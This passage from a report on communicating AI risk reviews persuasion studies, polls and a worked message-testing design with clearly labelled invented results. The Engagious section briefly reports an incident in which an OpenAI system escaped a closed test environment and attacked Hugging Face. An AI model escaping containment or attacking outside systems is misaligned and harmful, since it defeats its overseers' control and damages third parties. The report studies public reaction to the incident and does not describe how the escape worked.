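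Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules passed for everyday reasons will later help with larger dangers. A child-protection law that required tests before release and independent audits would give governments staff and legal powers that they could also use against those dangers. The researchers concede that politicians might instead pass age limits for chatbots and do nothing more. A campaigner who wants a testing law should therefore ask for one in the same message that describes the harm, because voters and legislators may not make the connection themselves.

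### Making a catastrophe believable

In 2024, researchers were already finding it hard to change people's estimates of catastrophic risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal surveys of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severely disempower humanity, read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate. In the main survey, 65 percent did not change their estimate, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

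AI Impacts included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It did poorly at raising people's estimates of the danger but got the third-highest rating for being compelling. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that asks people which message is compelling, including the test of 18 messages. People may call a message compelling because they found it interesting or well written, even if it didn't change what they believed.

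The argument that experts are worried, which campaigners use constantly, was the least effective at raising participants' estimates of the probability of extinction. A commenter suggested that it may have reassured them, because they were told that experts put the probability at around 5 percent, and their own median estimate was 11 percent.

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious also got disappointing results when it tested warnings from AI companies' leaders. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July the script said that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives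 did not. The messengers may have been part of the problem, because Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that people across party lines distrust large technology companies.

In August, Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with an account of how an OpenAI system escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

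This is the most useful practical finding here for talking about catastrophic risk, but the evidence for it is informal. Engagious gives no scores or participant numbers. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and by saying that AI is dehumanising instead of that it makes people dumber. Different people took part in a different month, when AI was in the news. Any of these differences could have helped.

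The incident is also evidence of a danger, but it doesn't give people a reason to care about that danger. A campaigner could follow the story with a prudential reason, such as "your bank could be next", or a moral one, such as "nobody has the right to run such experiments on strangers". Engagious did not compare the two.

Participants supported all six of the policies in the script, including government tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", which made them think of bureaucrats. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Like DuPont before the ozone treaty, they would accept limits that also applied to their rivals.

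Campaigners may change more minds when they have an hour instead of a few sentences. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him about the argument and raised objections. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among the 89 people whose answers to the two surveys they could match, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

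The rise in the median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from ranges such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, so when the middle person moved up one range, the median jumped 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. The event had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

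Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The argument may be more persuasive to people who have not heard it before, though these groups are too small to be sure.

The average estimate rose despite Kestin's objections. In an early round of the AI Impacts survey, however, participants who saw counterarguments were three times as likely to lower their estimates as to raise them. One difference is that Soares could answer Kestin's objections, whereas AI Impacts printed the counterarguments without a reply. Campaigners who mention objections should probably answer them in the same place.

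### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics say that warnings about extinction make people forget the harm AI is doing now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while others read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single style so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

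The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

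People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of both kinds, if they occurred, as about equally significant. Someone who took extinction literally could hardly give it the same rating as misinformation, so many participants may not have been picturing the deaths of everyone they knew. That could be another reason why messages about extinction do poorly in tests.

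A campaigner can therefore mention both kinds of danger with little risk that one will cancel out the other. Engagious' most successful script did this, starting with jobs, children and privacy and then turning to catastrophe. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every danger as serious without having to choose among them, while a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not show whether warnings about extinction divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

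### The pope's moral appeal

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the Catholic Church and often for the wider world. Leo's appeal is openly moral, like the argument from human dignity against autonomous weapons, but it has a much larger audience through churches and schools, whose reach no AI campaign group could match.

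Toscano and Stone tested the pope's moral language before the encyclical appeared. They showed American voters five statements about AI from public figures, without the speakers' names, in a survey published in January 2026. Leo's, which came from a message in November 2025, called on people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". It won the most agreement:

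| Speaker | Statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Developers must exercise moral judgement and build systems that reflect justice and reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, a Republican senator | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser | The United States must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
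| Marc Andreessen, a technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation to ourselves and our children | 32% |

Moral language alone cannot explain the result, because Andreessen's moral argument for building AI was the least popular statement, with almost as many voters disagreeing as agreeing. Leo's statement was also easier to accept than the others, because it asked developers to behave well without mentioning a law, a drawback or anyone who would lose out. A voter could agree with it and still oppose mandatory testing. The Institute for Family Studies has campaigned against federal attempts to override state AI laws, though it says it tried to word the questions neutrally.

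Toscano and Stone removed the names, so they measured the appeal of Leo's words without his authority, which an encyclical also relies on. Knowing that the argument comes from the pope might lead a Catholic to take it more seriously and someone who distrusts the Church to take it less seriously.

The survey therefore cannot show how the encyclical affected public opinion. Comparing polls from before and after May 2026 cannot show this either, because in the following months Americans also heard about the Hugging Face incident and about researchers resigning over AI safety. If the encyclical did change minds, it may have given its readers moral convictions that make them more willing to campaign for a testing law and less willing to accept a weakened one.

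## Drafting and testing a message

Most campaigners need particular people to make a particular decision, unlike a pope, who can address everyone who builds or uses AI. The steps below start with that decision because good wording can't make up for writing to the wrong person or promising a benefit that doesn't exist.

| Step | Example for a testing law | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and who takes it | A state senate committee votes on a testing bill in March | People agree with the message and ask what they are supposed to do |
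| 2. Check that the prudential claim is true for them | Would testing leave this company better off, and does that depend on its rivals? | Support vanishes when a rival refuses to test |
| 3. Choose the outcome | Agreement, action, a compromise or lasting compliance | Polls improve but nobody phones the senator |
| 4. Choose one appeal or both, and their order | Protect yourself, protect strangers, or both | Readers complain that someone is trying to work on them |
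| 5. Choose the speaker | An engineer, a doctor or a campaign group | Readers discuss the speaker's motives instead of the bill |
| 6. Test | Compare the message with another message and with none | The campaign's favourite does no better than silence |
| 7. Revise | Change one thing and test it on new people | The improvement disappears in the second test |

For the second step, a campaigner can ask what the company would do if its largest rival refused to test. If the company would stop testing too, the campaigner should ask it to support a law that binds both companies, since a voluntary pledge would not last.

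### Combining moral and self-interested reasons

Several experiments suggest that combining moral and self-interested reasons, such as saying that testing is both right and profitable, can weaken a request. *Mixed reasons, missed givings* (Feiler, Tost and Grant, 2012) describes an experiment in which an American university emailed alumni who had never donated. Some emails said that giving makes alumni feel good, some said that it makes a difference to students and staff, and some said both. Among the 994 people who opened the email, 6.5 percent of those who read one reason donated, compared with 3.0 percent of those who read both. The order of the two reasons made no difference.

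The problem was apparently mixing the two kinds of reason, not giving more than one. In a second experiment, with 159 students, two selfish reasons or two unselfish ones did as well as one, while one of each did worse. In a third, 88 students read a request from a charity for sick children. Those who read both kinds of reason were more aware that someone was trying to influence them, and more inclined to resist. Feiler and colleagues suggest that a mixed message looks as if its writer were trying to please several audiences at once.

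Only 46 of the alumni donated, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also wonder whether the effect would appear in negotiations, where people expect to talk about self-interest. A company deciding whether to back a testing law is probably more like a negotiator than a donor.

Mentioning money can weaken a moral appeal in the same way. Schwartz, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Advertising Energy Saving Programs*, showed 1,172 Americans an advertisement for a programme that would reduce their electricity use. People were more willing to enrol when the advertisement mentioned only the environment than when it mentioned only their bills (*d* = 0.27) or both (*d* = 0.17). Whichever advertisement they read, 41 to 44 percent gave money as a reason for their decision. But 24 percent gave an environmental reason after the environmental advertisement, compared with 17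 percent after the one that mentioned both.

People evidently thought of their electricity bills without being reminded. A campaigner can therefore leave out benefits the audience already has in mind, but still needs to tell an executive about the cost of repairing a faulty model after release if the executive has overlooked it.

Other studies also favour a single reason. Van den Broek, Bolderdijk and Steg (2017), in *Individual differences in values determine the relative persuasiveness*, found that environmental appeals worked better when they matched the reader's values than when they combined environmental and economic reasons. Ferguson, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *Warming up cool cooperators*, tested messages on 5,821 first-time blood donors in Australia. They predicted that the best message would mention the donor's good feeling, the benefit to patients and the reader's new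 identity as a donor, but the version that left out the benefit to patients did best.

The main evidence on the other side comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Don't get it or don't spread it*, Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021) tested messages telling Americans that precautions would protect them, their community or both. In March 2020 the community message did better than the personal one, and the combined message did not do significantly worse than the community one. In April, with nearly 4,000 participants, all three did about equally well. In December they sent the messages to 152,556 newsletter subscribers to promote a contact-tracing app. The combined message may have done best, but flaws in the random assignment make this uncertain.

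One possible explanation is that the pandemic messages described a single danger to the reader and everyone else, while the electricity advertisements combined two unrelated benefits. If so, a campaigner could safely tell voters that untested AI endangers "you and your neighbours", but should be more careful about telling an executive that testing is a duty and also saves money. For most messages, giving one reason is safer until a test shows that two work better. Yoon and Woolley's results suggest using a prudential reason if the audience doesn't care much about the cause.

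A campaigner can also make the moral and prudential appeals at different times. *When altruistic decisions shape egoistic motives*, a study of charitable giving, notes that people respond better to appeals about others in public and about themselves in private. It also describes how an altruistic decision can make people feel more moral and then more interested in their own benefit. A campaigner might therefore first ask a company to endorse testing in public because it is right, then show its directors in private how testing would help the business. Nobody appears to have tried this sequence on AI companies.

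### Choosing the speaker

People tend to trust a speaker who takes an unexpected position, and so to examine the argument less closely. Petty, Fleming and colleagues suggest in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* that this happens only when the position goes against the speaker's own interest. An engineer who would lose a bonus if tests delayed a release may therefore be a good advocate for a testing law. The head of a large AI company is a weaker choice, because listeners may suspect that the law would hurt smaller competitors more.

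The speaker also needs a believable connection to the reason. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe an experiment in which conservatives warmed to an invented Democratic candidate who defended progressive economic policies in terms of conservative values. But the conservatives had also read that the candidate held those values. They might have responded less favorably to a candidate who seemed to adopt them just to make the argument.

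People check an argument less carefully when they trust the speaker, so a campaign should test its message first without naming a speaker and then with a trusted speaker's name attached. If only the named version persuades people, they are responding to the speaker rather than the argument, and the message may fail when a local volunteer repeats it.

### What to measure

Campaigners cannot rely on their own sense of which messages will work. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, compared how well political professionals and ordinary people predicted the persuasiveness of 172 political messages. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

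Asking an audience which message is most persuasive, as the October 2025 test of 18 messages did, may not show which one works best. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combines 40 results and finds a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitudes. But *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) points out that such a correlation cannot show which of two messages works better. Suppose readers rate message A at 8 out of 10 and message B at 6, but A raises support for a law by 2 points and B by 5. If the readers who rated each message highest also changed their minds most, the correlation would be positive even though the ratings favour the less effective message.

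A better method is to show each person one message and then ask about the law. This can be useful even when the campaign wants people to act, which is harder to measure. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and finds that the relative persuasiveness of two versions is much the same whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A survey of attitudes can therefore help a campaign choose the more persuasive letter, but not predict how many people will act on it.

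### A worked test

Suppose a campaign wants voters to write to their state senators in support of a bill that would require testing before release. It wants to know whether to use a prudential or a moral argument, and whether to make it concrete or abstract. It writes four messages of about 50 words each:

| | Concrete | Abstract |
|---|---|---|
| **Prudential** | Imagine that you are in hospital, waiting for an operation. Criminals use a new AI model to shut down the hospital's computers, and your surgeon cannot see your scans. No independent expert had tested the model. Testing would make you safer. Support the bill to protect yourself. | Advanced AI could disrupt important services that you depend on. The disruption could come without warning and have serious effects on your life. Companies can release a new model that no independent expert has tested. Testing would make you safer. Support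 the bill to protect yourself. |
| **Moral** | Imagine that a stranger is in hospital, waiting for an operation. Criminals use a new AI model to shut down the hospital's computers, and her surgeon cannot see her scans. No independent expert had tested the model. Nobody has the right to put her in that danger. Support the bill because it is right. | Advanced AI could disrupt important services that other people depend on. The disruption could come without warning and have serious effects on their lives. Companies can release a new model that no independent expert has tested. Nobody has the right to put them in that danger. Support the bill because it is right. |

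Within each column, the harm stays the same and only the victim and the reason change. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of the four messages or to a control group, which reads 50 words on an unrelated subject. Everyone also reads the same neutral description of the bill, so the control group knows what it is judging.

Before the message, the survey asks how much people expect AI to affect them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg used a seven-point scale for this, from "not affected at all" to "very much affected". The answers would show whether the prudential messages work better on people who feel exposed. After the message, the survey asks participants to:

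- rate their support for the bill from 0 to 100
- decide whether to send their senator a letter, which the campaign then delivers
- choose the shortest testing period they would accept if the alternative were no law: 90, 60, 30 or 14 days
- say whether they would still support the bill if foreign companies did not have to test
- identify the reason the message gave

The question about testing periods measures willingness to compromise, which decreased in response to moral messages in the experiments on hiring algorithms. The question about foreign companies is meant to detect support that would end if a rival abandoned the limits. The last question checks whether readers noticed the difference between the frames, a check that Jordan and colleagues did not include in their pandemic studies.

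#### How many people to recruit

Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Let *d* be the true difference between two groups in standard deviations, and *n* the number of people in each group. The standard error of the measured difference, which describes how much it varies by chance, is √(2/*n*). The result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

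*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Halving the difference the campaign wants to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. With the unrounded 15.68, it needs 392 people per group to detect a difference of 0.2 and 1,568 to detect a difference of 0.1.

The difference between two frames is usually smaller than the effect of either message compared with none, because both messages make the same request and mention many of the same facts, and so share much of their effect. In Jordan and colleagues' first study, the effect compared with no message was 0.33 for the community message and 0.17 for the personal one. Across the first two studies, the difference between them was 0.16. If two messages had effects of 0.24 and 0.20, the campaign would need 9,800 people per group to detect the difference.

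Testing every combination of the two features takes somewhat fewer people than testing each feature separately. To compare the frames, the campaign can pool the two prudential groups and the two moral groups, so it needs 784 people per message to have 1,568 for each frame. It can then regroup the same people to compare concrete messages with abstract ones. A control group of 784 brings the total to 3,920. Real campaigns run tests of about this size. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments by American political campaigns with more than 500,000 respondents, or about 3,400 per experiment.

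Some questions need many more people. The campaign would need 3,136 people per message to detect a difference of 0.1 between how much being concrete helps a moral message and how much it helps a prudential one. If 4 percent of one group sent letters and 5 percent of the other did, the campaign would need about 6,700 people in each group to distinguish that difference from chance.

Four weeks later, the campaign repeats the survey without showing the messages again. If it expects 70 percent of people to reply, it should start with 1,120 per group, or 5,600 in all.

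#### Reading the results

These invented results are for the 3,920 people who answered both surveys. The standard deviation of support is 25 points.

| Group | Support | Sent a letter | Would accept 30 days or less | Support after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | 3% | 62% | 60 |
| Prudential, concrete | 65 | 4% | 62% | 61 |
| Prudential, abstract | 62 | 3% | 62% | 60 |
| Moral, concrete | 66 | 4% | 55% | 63 |
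| Moral, abstract | 63 | 4% | 57% | 61 |

The moral messages averaged one point more support than the prudential ones, which could easily be chance. The concrete messages beat the abstract ones by three points, which is significant. The six-point difference between the moral and prudential frames in willingness to accept 30 days is also significant. If the bill's sponsors expect to bargain, the campaign should use the concrete prudential message. The figures for letters show that people agreed but didn't do much about it, so the campaign might next try making the letter easier to send.

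The concrete moral message seems to have lasted best, with support still three points above the control group's after four weeks. But the campaign noticed this result only because it was the highest of four, and the highest result is usually partly due to luck. With 784 people per group, the best and worst of four equally persuasive messages would still differ by an average of 1.8 points by chance. The campaign should test this message again on new people before relying on it.

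A test should also include several versions of each message. A concrete story about surgery might succeed because readers dislike the thought of surgery, and a concrete story about a bank could then fail. With only one text of each kind, researchers cannot tell whether the result applies to concrete messages in general.

A campaigner who wants to persuade five chief executives cannot run such an experiment on them, but testing the letter on former executives is a reasonable substitute. Former executives can look for errors in the prudential claim and say what they would have done after reading the letter, though they no longer have a company to lose.

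### The ethics of fitting reasons to audiences

When Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked American liberals to pick an environmental message for a conservative audience, 73 percent chose the one that appealed to conservative values. On average, these people would have felt slightly more comfortable and sincere using the other message. One participant who refused the conservative message said it "felt too disingenuous". Another, who accepted it, said that not being conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either".

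The easiest kind of tailoring to defend is offering a true reason that isn't the speaker's own. A doctor who worries about a patient's lungs can honestly tell a vain patient that smoking ages the skin. Similarly, a campaigner who cares about strangers can tell a company that testing would save it money. The campaigner is giving the company information relevant to its own reasons for acting. People can also pass a law without agreeing on why it is good.

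Critics can call this manipulation, because the campaigner picks a reason for its effect on the listener rather than its merit. Testing strengthens this worry, since a campaign that keeps whatever works may end up with whatever frightens people most. The story about the surgeon, for example, could be effective because it makes a rare event feel likely. A campaign can reduce this danger by testing only arguments it believes are accurate and would defend as good reasons for that audience.

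Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, objects to treating persuasion in general as manipulation, because doing so denies the legitimacy of election campaigns and insults the voters they persuade. Stafford adds that existing ways of personalising messages do not have strong effects. That weakens both the charge that personalised messages overpower people's judgement and the practical case for personalising them.

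One test for manipulation is whether the audience would object if it learned how the campaigner had chosen the argument. The test is imperfect because people resist when they notice an attempt to persuade them, even if the reasons are good, as Feiler and colleagues found. Still, it can identify arguments chosen out of contempt for the audience. One liberal in Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's study chose the conservative message because conservatives supposedly don't care about the poor. Conservatives would resent that reasoning, and it is probably wrong, since Reinero and colleagues found that care and compassion was the top value for most conservatives.

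Hiding one's main reason is harder to justify. Campaigners don't have to list every motive, but some motives would change what the audience thinks it is agreeing to. If a group wants a testing law mainly as a step towards banning superintelligence, a legislator who supports tests but opposes a ban would want to know. British abolitionists hid their main reason in 1806, when they presented a partial ban on the slave trade as a way to hurt France. Many people would excuse them because they were trying to end the slave trade. Campaigners for limits on AI could claim the same excuse, but their opponents may feel just as certain that their own cause is right.

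Overstating a risk is worse than leaving out a motive, because it gives people false information about the decision itself. Even a campaigner who thinks the stakes justify exaggerating may lose support if it is discovered. Suppose an honest message gives a 40 percent chance of winning a legislator's vote, an exaggerated one gives 50 percent, and exposure before the vote would cut the chance to 10 percent. Exaggerating then lowers the overall chance if the probability of exposure is above 25 percent. Politicians talk to one another, which is one reason ControlAI tells its campaigners to avoid arguments that others can't repeat. The calculation also covers only one vote, and a legislator who catches a campaigner exaggerating may ignore the next warning, even if it is true.
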